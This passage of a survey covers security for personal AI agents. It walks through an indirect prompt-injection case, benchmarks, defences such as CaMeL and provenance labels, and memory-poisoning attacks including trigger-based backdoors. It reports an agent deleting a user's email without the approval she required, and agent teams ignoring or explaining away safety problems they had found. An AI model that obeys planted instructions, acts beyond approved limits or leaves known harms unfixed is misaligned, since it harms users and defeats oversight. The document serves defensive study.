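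Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, attributes his results to many small choices in design and training. His agents ran on the commercial Codex harness with a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model anyone can download for free. The agents recorded confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files, and scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard using one graphics card and no internet connection. With this setup, no supplier could watch what the agents did or cut them off.

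### OpenClaw, an agent that anyone can run

Claude Code and Codex are commercial products built mainly for programmers, while OpenClaw is free, open-source software for people who aren't programmers. OpenClaw took its present name in late January 2026, and by May it had 373,000 stars on GitHub, a measure of interest rather than use. For comparison, Auto-GPT received 44,000 stars in its first week.

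OpenClaw runs on a computer that its owner leaves switched on, and connects a language model to messaging services such as WhatsApp. The owner messages it as they would a person, and it can use the computer's files, shell and browser to carry out the request. *You Could've Invented OpenClaw* rebuilds its core in about 400 lines of Python. Most of the full program's complexity comes from handling several messaging channels, sessions and agents at once and keeping them running day and night.

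OpenClaw's memory consists of ordinary text files. *How AI Agents Remember* (2026), by a user of the program, stresses that each conversation starts with no memory. The harness makes the agent seem continuous by loading files that describe who it is, along with selected long-term knowledge and a log of recent days, and by searching the rest when needed. Owners can read and correct these files, and delete any rule they dislike.

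Everyday uses of agents are modest. For example, a timer starts an agent at seven in the morning, and the agent checks the weather, inbox and calendar and sends its owner a summary. When it later finds a meeting request in the inbox, it drafts a reply. It can also send the reply without asking if its settings allow this, as Auto-GPT's continuous mode did.

The same breadth of access makes ordinary mistakes damaging, even when no attacker is involved. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that OpenClaw had begun deleting her email although she had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. OpenClaw had behaved well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary. She concluded that the summary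 had omitted her instruction. A rule enforced by the harness, such as requiring confirmation before any deletion, would have remained in force because it would not have been part of the conversation.

freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes another way to limit the damage, which is to run separate agents for separate channels. The agent that answers its owner's private messages can use the calendar, while the one in a team's support channel sees only the product documentation. A mistake in the support channel then cannot reach the calendar, as long as the two agents do not share a shell or a set of files.

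## Hostile text and the defences in interface and planning, 2023 to 2026

OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's email without any attacker involved. An attacker could cause similar damage on purpose, because anyone who knows the address of a person with an email assistant can send a message that ends up in the model's context. Prompt injection works because instructions and data both reach the model as text, and Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, point out that language models have no formal way to distinguish the two. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call this failure "instruction boundary collapse".

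The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never runs the contents. A language model has no separate input for data. Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that there was no known reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one category of text while safely applying them to another.

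### One email, step by step

Suppose Maya asks her email assistant to summarise the morning's messages and send Bob the file he asks for in one of them. The assistant has no special defences.

1. The harness adds Maya's request to the context, and the model calls the tool that reads the inbox.
2. The tool returns three messages. Bob wants the agenda for tomorrow's meeting, and a shop is advertising a sale. The third message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the company's salary file to an outside address.
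3. The harness appends all three messages to the context, after Maya's request.
4. The model chooses its next tool call. If it treats the stranger's sentence as an instruction, it fetches the salary file and sends it to the stranger.
5. The model then sends Bob the agenda and writes the summary. If the summary leaves out the extra email, Maya has no reason to check her sent messages.

Every tool worked as its makers intended, and the assistant used only permissions that Maya had given it. The stranger needed no password.

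### How AgentDojo measures attacks

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for such attacks, simulates an office, a workplace chat, a travel agency and a bank. An agent gets 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, and 74 tools between the four environments. Some of the simulated data, such as the body of an email, has a slot for an attacker's text. The benchmark pairs every task with every attacker's goal in the same environment, which gives

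$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629$$

security cases, in the order office, chat, travel and bank. After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated mailboxes and accounts to determine whether the user's task and the attacker's goal succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the planted text might hijack it too.

In 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried it. Attacks on GPT-4o in the chat environment succeeded in 92% of cases, probably because attackers controlled a large share of what the tools returned there. One travel attack, which required the agent to book an expensive hotel and also email out the user's personal information, never succeeded. The agent often managed only one of the two.

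### Filters on the input

The simplest defences change what reaches the model. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues compared several of them on AgentDojo using GPT-4o in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The table also includes tool selection and CaMeL, two designs that restrict planning. The CaMeL figures come from its developers because Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce them.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
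|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Mark outside text as data | 71.7% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool result | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Detect hostile text and stop | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Remove suspicious text with another model | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Choose the tools before reading anything | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |

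The detector stopped most attacks, but its false alarms halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. The filter that removed suspicious text did much better. It uses a separate language model to rewrite each tool result before the agent receives it.

These filters depend on a detector or the model itself recognising hostile text. But a request to send a file to an accountant may be routine in one email and an attack in another, and the wording alone does not show which. Defences that pass fixed tests also often fail against attackers who adapt. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attributed their own perfect score partly to the benchmark's weak attacks, and they built a stronger test in which a model keeps rewriting a failed attack using feedback from earlier attempts.

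Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks fails by the standards of computer security, because an attacker can keep looking for the remaining 1%. If each differently worded message had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 100 of them would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Training the model to rank instructions

Developers can also train the model to rank instructions by their source, an approach known as an instruction hierarchy. They give the model examples in which instructions conflict, and reward it for following the higher-ranking one. The operator's profile usually ranks above the user's request, and both rank above anything a tool returns. A model trained this way should treat the stranger's sentence as part of an email to summarise.

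This assumes that the model can track where each passage came from, and that its training carries over to wording it has not seen. The method needs no new harness and lets the agent revise its plans. However, the ranking is a learned tendency, so nobody can guarantee that it will hold for the next message.

The ranking is also hard to apply to some requests. Maya wants the assistant to take direction from an email on one point, which file Bob needs. Ignoring every request in an email would stop the attack, but it would also keep the assistant from doing its job.

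### Fixing the plan before reading

An agent can make some of its choices before the model reads any outside text. In the version Debenedetti and colleagues tested, the model first selects the tools that the task requires, and the harness blocks the rest. If Maya wanted only a summary, the assistant would select only the tool for reading email, so it could not forward anything. In their test, this defence cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%.

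The defence fails when the task and the attack need the same tools, as they did in 17% of AgentDojo's cases. Maya's full request is an example, because the assistant must be able to send a file to Bob. The defence also fails when the agent cannot know which tools it needs until it has read something. If a user gives the agent several tasks without clearing its context, planted text can also take effect later, when a new task makes the right tool available.

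Plan-then-execute designs fix the steps as well as the tools. From Maya's request alone, the model would plan to read the messages, find out which file Bob wants, send it to him and write a summary. The stranger's sentence can't add a step because the model reads it after the plan is fixed. But the assistant still has to read the inbox to find the name of the file, and hostile text there can influence which file it chooses.

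In April 2023 Willison proposed using two models to keep hostile text away from the planner. The planning model has the tools and never receives outside text, which goes instead to a reading model without tools. The harness stores the reading model's answers under labels, so the planning model can, for example, have the harness show the user a summary without the summary entering the planning model's context.

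Willison describes a related design in which a separate sub-agent reads each file and can report only whether the file is relevant. Hostile text in a file can cause that file to be wrongly included or left out, but it cannot change the answer for any other file.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in the two-model design. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. An attacker who can plant text in the notes can make the reading model return a different address. The planning model then follows the correct plan and sends the document to the attacker, without ever reading any hostile text.

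### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's answer in 2025 was CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". It keeps the two models and adds an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs the plan and tracks where every value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts fit together:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of the language Python.
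2. The interpreter runs the program. When a line requires information from outside text, the interpreter calls the reading model, which has no tools and returns an answer in a fixed form, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter attaches tags to each value. They record the value's sources and who may read it.
4. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool, which is a short function written in advance. The function checks the tool's inputs and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

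The tags follow the data. If the interpreter computes a value $y$ from $x_1, \dots, x_k$, then $y$ keeps all of their sources:

$$\text{sources}(y) = \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \text{sources}(x_i)$$

An address that the reading model finds in an email therefore still counts as coming from that email.

For Maya's request, the planning model might write this program:

```
messages = read_inbox("today")
name = ask_reader("Which file does Bob want?", messages)
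file = get_file(name)
send_email(to=address_book("Bob"), attachment=file)
show_user(ask_reader("Summarise these messages", messages))
```

Suppose the company's policy allows sending a file only if the recipient's address comes from the user or the address book and the file's sharing settings let that person read it. The policy cannot also require a trusted file name, because the name comes from the inbox and always counts as untrusted.

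| Effect of the stranger's message | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Bob gets the agenda |
| It contains an instruction to forward the salary file to a stranger | The program has no such step, so nothing happens |
| It makes the reading model name the salary file | Bob may not read that file, so the interpreter denies the call |
| It makes the reading model write a false summary | Maya sees the false summary |

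The tags would matter more if Bob were a new client whose address appeared only in his message. The program would then have to get the address from the reading model, and the interpreter would mark it as untrusted. The check would block Bob's real address as well as a false one, because the tags record where an address came from, not whether it is genuine. The system could ask Maya to approve the recipient.

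Policies can be looser than the one in this example. Aktagon's *CaMeL* (2026) describes a calendar policy that allows an invitation if all the participants may read the event's details, or if the user named them all directly. If Maya had typed Bob's address herself, a rule like this would let the salary file go to him by mistake.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains why adding tags to an ordinary agent would not work. When one model both reads the inbox and writes the tool call, hostile text could have influenced every word of the call. All the call's inputs would therefore count as untrusted, and a policy that required trusted inputs would block every email the agent tried to send. CaMeL's planning model never reads the inbox, so the parts of the program it writes remain trusted.

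*Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (Schneier on Security, 2025) said CaMeL seemed to be an important advance. Willison called it the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. Those guarantees depend on CaMeL's interpreter and its policies, so they still hold when hostile text manipulates the model that reads it.

### The cost in usefulness

Aktagon reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. The loss can be much larger with other models. In the earlier table, GPT-4o completed 53.6% of tasks with CaMeL and 83.0% without a defence, though different teams ran the two tests. Nikolaou and colleagues later ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks.

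That run included no attacks, yet CaMeL blocked at least 17 harmless tasks because their programs broke a policy. At least 22 more tasks failed because the program did not do what the user wanted. A better planning model would probably reduce these failures, but the number of harmless tasks blocked depends more on the policies, which people have to write and maintain for every tool.

Asking the user to approve blocked calls would let some of these tasks finish, but people who get too many requests may start approving everything. Willison also worries about relying on users to think through security policies, which he finds hard even after two decades of working in application security.

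The extra steps also use more text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) estimates how much for related designs on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, basic tracking used about 4,300 input tokens per office task. Adding stored variables and a reading model raised this to about 8,600, and a planner designed for more autonomy raised it to about 22,400. Most of the input was cached, which reduced the cost.

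CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so a long task can fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to check the whole program before it runs. For example, a security team might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If a path through the program skips the approval, CaMeLoT sends that path back to the planning model, which rewrites the program.

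In one test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL cannot express, so the result shows what CaMeLoT can add rather than how often CaMeL fails. CaMeLoT also cannot replace the later checks, because it could fully reproduce only 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies. Some of the other six depend on facts that are unknown until the program runs.

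### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL controls what an agent does with information, but it cannot ensure that the information is true. In Maya's case, the stranger's message could cause the summary to state falsely that Bob had cancelled the meeting. The assistant would take no forbidden action, but Maya might stay at home. Debenedetti and colleagues had already described this problem for designs that isolate the planner. Text in a hotel's listing can make the model recommend that hotel without otherwise affecting the agent's behaviour.

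Hostile text can also influence actions that the policy allows. If the policy lets Bob read both the agenda and an old price list, hostile text could cause the reading model to pick the price list, and the interpreter would send it to him.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies two more gaps. CaMeL trusts the user's first request, so if a user copies a stranger's text into it, that text gets the same authority as the user's own words. An attacker may also learn secrets from side channels, indirect signs such as how long a program takes to run. The paper proposes making the running time independent of confidential data.

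Because CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, it also offers no protection against operator misuse. If an intruder writes the request, the planning model writes a program to carry it out, and the interpreter enforces whatever policies the intruder has chosen. CaMeL could even help the intruder by protecting their agent from instructions planted on decoy servers like those of Pasquini and colleagues.

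### Agents that use screens

Browser agents are especially exposed to hostile text. Anthropic explains that any page, embedded document or advertisement can carry planted instructions, and that a browser agent can take many different actions if it follows them. Separating trusted from untrusted content, as CaMeL requires, is also harder for these agents because a screen mixes trusted buttons with reviews, messages and advertisements written by strangers.

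A planner that writes its whole program in advance has to prepare for every screen that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) therefore adapted CaMeL to write plans with loops and branches for different situations. These plans ran to about 213 lines, compared with 52 on AgentDojo.

*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing a small new program before each action. In its example, a shop owner asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's description field. A sentence in the review could make the agent choose the title field instead. Even if the agent chose the right field, a misleading advertisement could make it click in the wrong place.

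Secure-CUA hides the review and the advertisement from the planning model. The model writes a program that fixes the action, which is typing into the description field, and leaves a gap for the text. A separate model then reads the review and supplies that text. In symbols, the action at step $t$ is

$$a_t = f_t\big(o_t^{T},\, q_t(o_t^{U})\big)$$

where $o_t^{T}$ is the trusted part of the screen and $o_t^{U}$ the untrusted part. The function $q_t$ determines what the agent may take from the untrusted part, and $f_t$ determines how it may use it. The system fixes both functions before it reads any untrusted text. It then finds the description field on a version of the screen that still has the review and the advertisement hidden.

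Choudhary and colleagues tested Secure-CUA, which plans anew at each step, on 400 tasks from four simulated websites, using three models. It completed 53.55% of the tasks, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for a version of CaMeL that planned each task in advance. Planning at each step therefore recovered nearly all of the completion rate lost by planning in advance.

These runs contained no attacks. The argument for Secure-CUA's security is a proof, which assumes that the system has correctly labelled everything on the screen that a stranger could control. This is reasonable for a shopping site whose developer marks the reviews as untrusted, but much harder to achieve on a whole desktop. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) notes that the text description of a screen's contents can omit items or put them in the wrong group, so a permission for one part of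 the screen may cover something outside it. The paper's agent can use answers from untrusted text freely only for harmless actions, such as scrolling or replying to the user.

### Success rates against current models

Attacks on widely used models succeed much less often than they did in 2024, but the success rate still depends heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

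As in Fang and colleagues' tests on websites, some situations seem to have resisted every attempt while others were easy to exploit, so the average success rate for a single attempt is a poor guide to a particular user's risk.

Later models resisted attacks much better. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an outside test of prompt injection.

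In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks typed directly into the chat but failed more often against those that arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The difference matters because strangers reach other people's agents through tools and outside content. An attacker who can send messages to thousands of assistants would have a good chance of hijacking some of them even at a success rate of 2%, like the one in Gray Swan's test.

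A model that is better at resisting hijacking is not necessarily better at resisting a harmful operator. The same system card reports that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with human misuse, and accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify, somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

Most of these tests also miss attacks that take effect slowly. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions. Memory poisoning is one such attack, because the harm may come long after a test like AgentDojo would have ended.

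## Safeguards in memory, profile and action, 2024 to 2026

The stranger's email to Maya's assistant could work only while it was in the model's context window. Long-term memory gives an attacker more time. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that falsely says the user wants all outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the preference could leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

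The agent's update step $U$ copies hostile text from the observation $o_t$ into the memory $M_t$. Closing the session clears the history $h_t$ but not the memory. When a later request resembles the hostile entry, the retrieval step $R$ puts the entry back into the context as $m_t$, where it usually looks like any other note the agent has taken.

### How hostile text gets into memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four routes by which untrusted text can enter an agent's memory. An outside text may contain an instruction to remember something. The agent's profile may include a vague rule to save useful information, which the model may apply to hostile text. Compaction can carry the text into a saved summary, because summaries rarely distinguish between sources. Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable skill, including any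 step an attacker inserted.

Dash and colleagues tried such attacks on OpenClaw and on Hermes, a similar agent that also writes its own skills. On average, 50.46% of the attacks succeeded, where success means that the hostile entry was saved in the memory store. Agents that saved and retrieved memories more readily were easier to attack.

A text can also become more dangerous when an agent saves it to memory. In an example from *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a supplier's PDF contains a payment procedure valid only until June 30. The agent saves the procedure without the date, and on July 13 it pays an invoice into an obsolete account. *MemSecBench* tested 310 such cases on 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. The hostile content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and later caused the intended harm in 50.3%. These rates assume that the content has already reached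 the agent.

### What a planted memory can do

In *AgentPoison*, an early study, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted records that an agent would retrieve only when a request contained a certain phrase, called a trigger. They used an algorithm to search for a trigger that moved the request's embedding into an otherwise empty region, where the planted records were the closest matches. The agent handled requests without the trigger almost as well as before. The attack worked only if the attacker could add records to the store and the user's request contained the trigger.

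The researchers attacked a driving agent, a ReAct question-answering agent and a health-records agent, using GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. Twenty planted records among 23,000 were enough for the driving agent. In 81.2% of requests with the trigger, the agent retrieved only planted records, and the intended harm, such as a collision, followed in 62.6%. Some of that harm probably had other causes, since a rival attack on one question-answering agent scored 45.1% for final harm even though planted records filled the results in only 1.2% of cases. That agent answered only about half of its ordinary questions correctly.

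*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, by Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), introduced MINJA, an attack that needs no direct access to the agent's memory. The attacker, an ordinary user, asks questions that lead the agent to write false reasoning and save it as an example for later. The agent might write that one patient's data is now under another patient's number. When someone then asks about the first patient, the agent follows the example and looks up the second patient's prescription.

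MINJA planted its records in the memory of shopping, health-record and exam-question agents running GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 98.2% of attempts, and 76.8% of attacks then produced the false reasoning. The attack depends on all users sharing one memory. Giving each user a separate memory prevents it, unless the attacker takes over somebody's account.

A planted memory can also change which tools an agent uses. Xu, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *From Storage to Steering* (March 2026) with GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They took 36 tools from each of two popular agent-building kits, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and paired a safe version of each tool with a risky one. A planted preference made the agents choose the risky tool in 97.2% to 100% of trials. Another kind of entry made them carry out steps in an unsafe order, such as transferring money before an audit, in 52.8% to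 69.4% of trials. Neither happened when the memory was empty or harmless.

Neither adding 100 harmless records nor putting a warning in the risky tool's description helped much. Correcting the agent in conversation had no lasting effect because the planted entry stayed in memory. Summarising text before saving it blocked more than a third of the planted preferences, but the rest worked every time.

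Xu and colleagues then separated memory by role, with the developer's rules in one store and the user's preferences in another. In a second version, they also told the model that rules outrank preferences. The table shows how often the agents still chose the risky tool.

| Model and kit | One store | Two stores | Two stores and a priority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, LangChain | 100% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
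| GPT-5 mini, LlamaIndex | 97.2% | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, LangChain | 97.2% | 50.0% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, LlamaIndex | 100% | 94.4% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, LangChain | 100% | 100% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, LlamaIndex | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Separate stores alone did little because the entries from both ended up in the same prompt. The priority rule helped some models a great deal, but it was another instruction that a model could fail to follow. In most of the remaining failures, the model had both the rule and a strongly worded preference in its context and followed the preference.

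The test is somewhat harsh, because agents have memory partly to follow stored preferences. These agents had no record of who had expressed the preference in this test.

Yang and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and planted text in a single tool result. They then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks with each of five memory systems. The agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs. When another model refined the text for each memory system, the range was 30.1% to 71.0%.

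The design of the memory made a large difference. Graphiti, which stores facts as a network of relations, saved the hostile text almost every time but retrieved it for only about a third of later tasks. Ordinary use also dilutes an attack. When the memory already held around fifty earlier conversations, the agent pursued the attacker's goal in at most 5.3% of later tasks, though with one system 45.2% of runs still included at least one such task.

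### Labels that record where a memory came from

A provenance label records the source of an entry, which gives the harness a reason to treat a stranger's note differently from the user's own statement. The harness has to write the label itself, because a model that has read hostile text might write a false one. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested such labels in November 2026 on a simulated back-office assistant that pays invoices and sends reports. Suppose a supplier emails it a new bank account:

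1. The assistant saves the account number. The harness labels the entry untrusted, records the email as its source and sets it to expire after 20 sessions.
2. Some weeks later, the user asks the assistant to pay the supplier. The only account number in memory is the one from the email.
3. If the model proposes a payment to that account, the harness stops it and shows the user the number and its source.
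4. If the user approves, the harness saves the number again as the user's own statement. It no longer expires, and the user will not have to confirm it again.

Motwani planted 150 items for each of six models. Some were standing instructions to send material to an outside address, some contradicted details the user had given, and others added details the user had never given. The table shows how often a planted item later caused a wrong action. With enforced labels, the simulated user approved one bad request in ten.

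| Model | No defence | Labels shown to the model | Labels enforced by the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Showing the label was enough for four of the six models. All six preferred the trusted entry whenever they used one of two conflicting entries. But when only untrusted entries were available, Llama used them for real actions in 347 of 349 cases, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini never did. Enforcement is safer because an operator may not know in advance how a model will behave, and an update can change that behavior.

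Enforcement costs the user some time even when nobody is attacking. Each run had 105 requests with a known right answer, and they relied on 15 legitimate details that had arrived from outside. Each detail required one exchange with the user, so the assistant could not finish

$$\frac{15}{105} \approx 14\%$$

of the requests by itself. The cost depends on how many outside facts an agent relies on, and a repeated payment to the same supplier adds nothing.

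The harness also needs a rule for merging entries. If it combines a user's statement with an untrusted note on the same subject, the cautious choice is to give the result the lower level of trust:

$$\text{trust}(\text{merged}) = \min(\text{trust}_1, \text{trust}_2)$$

But this downgrades the user's own statement, which then expires along with the note. When Motwani showed labels without enforcing them, agents kept asking for details the user had already given. When the harness enforced the labels, it never merged trusted and untrusted entries, and the repeated questions stopped.

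Labels on an agent's memories are useful only if they survive the agent's own rewriting. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes an agent that summarises a hostile web page. The resulting note looks like the agent's own and is no longer linked to the page. *MemLineage* (2026) addresses this by cryptographically signing every entry and recording which earlier entries the model derived it from. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly bases permission to act on the platform's records rather than on how trustworthy the memory's wording sounds.

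Motwani's planted texts were simple and were not tailored to the defence, and the simulated user always answered correctly when asked. A real user might look up the account number in the same fraudulent email and give it to the assistant.

### Checks on what to save and what to retrieve

A harness can also inspect an entry's content before saving it. This works for text that contains a suspicious command, but not for a plain false statement, which has nothing to flag. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested Aegis, the author's own memory product, with false facts such as the wrong number of playlists on a music service. Aegis's screening caught 83.2% of prompt injections in a separate test but accepted all 360 false memories. Those memories made up 1.2% of the store, yet the agent's accuracy on questions about its memories fell from 85% to 30%.

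Some systems calculate a trust score instead. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), the harness saves only entries with a high enough score, then lowers the score as they age. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) finds that a confident tone can earn a false entry a high score when the system judges trust from content. It therefore caps the score according to the source:

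$$\text{trust} = \min(\text{provenance},\ \text{content})$$

Under this rule, a persuasive entry from an unknown website can never score higher than the website itself.

Aegis used provenance to rank memories, adding a bonus for trusted sources to a score for similarity to the question. With its original settings, the bonus could outweigh a similarity advantage of only 0.175. The false memories had an advantage of 0.32 because their wording resembled the questions, so the defence had no detectable effect. Karunanidhi then raised the bonus to 0.245. Similarity had a weight of 0.45, so with everything else equal an untrusted memory could now outrank a trusted one only if

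$$0.45\,(s_{\text{untrusted}} - s_{\text{trusted}}) > 0.245,$$

which requires a similarity advantage of more than 0.54. This kept the false memories out, but it also shut out honest ones. When the correct evidence itself came from untrusted sources, none of it survived the ranking for any of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to about 4%. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved memories may be untrusted, but has not built such a system.

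*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on conversations without attacks and found no detectable loss of accuracy. Together, the four increased the number of tokens by 4.5%. However, the provenance check never blocked anything because every message came from a user, so how much it would disrupt ordinary use is unknown. Another defence, which used a model to judge retrieved memories, withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. A blind review of 50 of the withheld memories found good reason to distrust only two.

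### Expiry and rollback

An expiry date limits how long a planted entry can stay in memory before it takes effect, but it also removes useful facts that the agent needs only occasionally. In Motwani's test without attacks, enforced labels left 1% to 7% of requests without a detail they needed, although some models had never saved the detail.

Rollback means undoing an entry's effects after someone discovers that its source was hostile. The harness has to find the notes, summaries and merged entries that the source influenced. After Motwani withdrew the hostile documents, 67% to 93% of the planted items that her agents had saved remained in memory when entries had no source labels, and none remained when entries were labeled. She did not measure how many legitimate memories were also removed, which could be many because facts noted in the same session shared a source label.

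MemSecBench counted a repair as successful only if the hostile entry was gone or harmless and every required good memory had survived. Agents managed this in 56.1% of poisoned cases. They had to find the hostile entry themselves after a general request to clean up, which is harder than withdrawing a known document.

### Tampered instruction files and skills

The profile is an even better place than memory to plant a hostile instruction, because the harness loads the profile in every session without having to search for it. When a programmer downloads a stranger's project, the download includes the project's instruction file, which the agent may load as though the operator had written it. A model that ranks instructions by source may then give the file more authority than it would give a web page.

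A skill can be worse because it may include a program as well as instructions. Dash and colleagues report that Hermes could turn a finished task into a skill without any inspection of the content. Hermes also revised its skills after using them, and treated every step that ran without an error as sound. A hostile step that caused no error could therefore stay in the skill through many revisions, and later steps could come to depend on it.

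Voyager's check that a task was completed would catch a program that doesn't work, but not one that makes a tool in the game and also copies a private file.

The usual safeguards are signing and review. A publisher signs a file with a private key, and the harness uses the matching public key to confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. Signing stops someone from altering a trusted company's skill on its way to the user. It does not protect the user if the company was careless or dishonest, and it does not cover anything the skill downloads while it runs.

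A person also has to read the skill before its first use and after every change. Version control makes this easier by showing which lines changed. The harness can also deny the agent permission to edit its own instruction file, as Sumers and colleagues proposed for their shopping assistant's code. The agent can then propose an improvement for a person to accept. These measures slow self-improvement, and a reviewer can still miss a harmful line in a long script.

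### Who is responsible for safety in a team

Even a profile that no one has tampered with can cause harm by giving each agent in a team too narrow a job. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams did better on business goals but followed ethical rules less well.

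In November 2026, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated the cause. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost \$4,000 and discharging one cost \$500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to \$1,000 or less. With 28 cases among 100 patients, it could not do both. Catching 27 of them costs at least

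$$\frac{27 \times 4000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = 1445 \text{ dollars}$$

per patient. A program that kept to the budget could treat at most 14 patients, so it had to miss at least half of the cases.

A single agent wrote the whole program, while in the team a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The team's program caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's results by itself, or in a team on a different task, therefore don't reliably predict how safely a team will act.

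Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which nobody acts because each can assume another will. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they found a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across the models, single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more of the cases than teams did. The difference fell to 3.9 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

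Srinivasan and colleagues then changed the agents' instructions. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more, though unevenly across models. The most reliable method combined a safety lead with a safety specification, which the manager wrote before dividing the work. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of single agents. On the news task, it nearly did, except with Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

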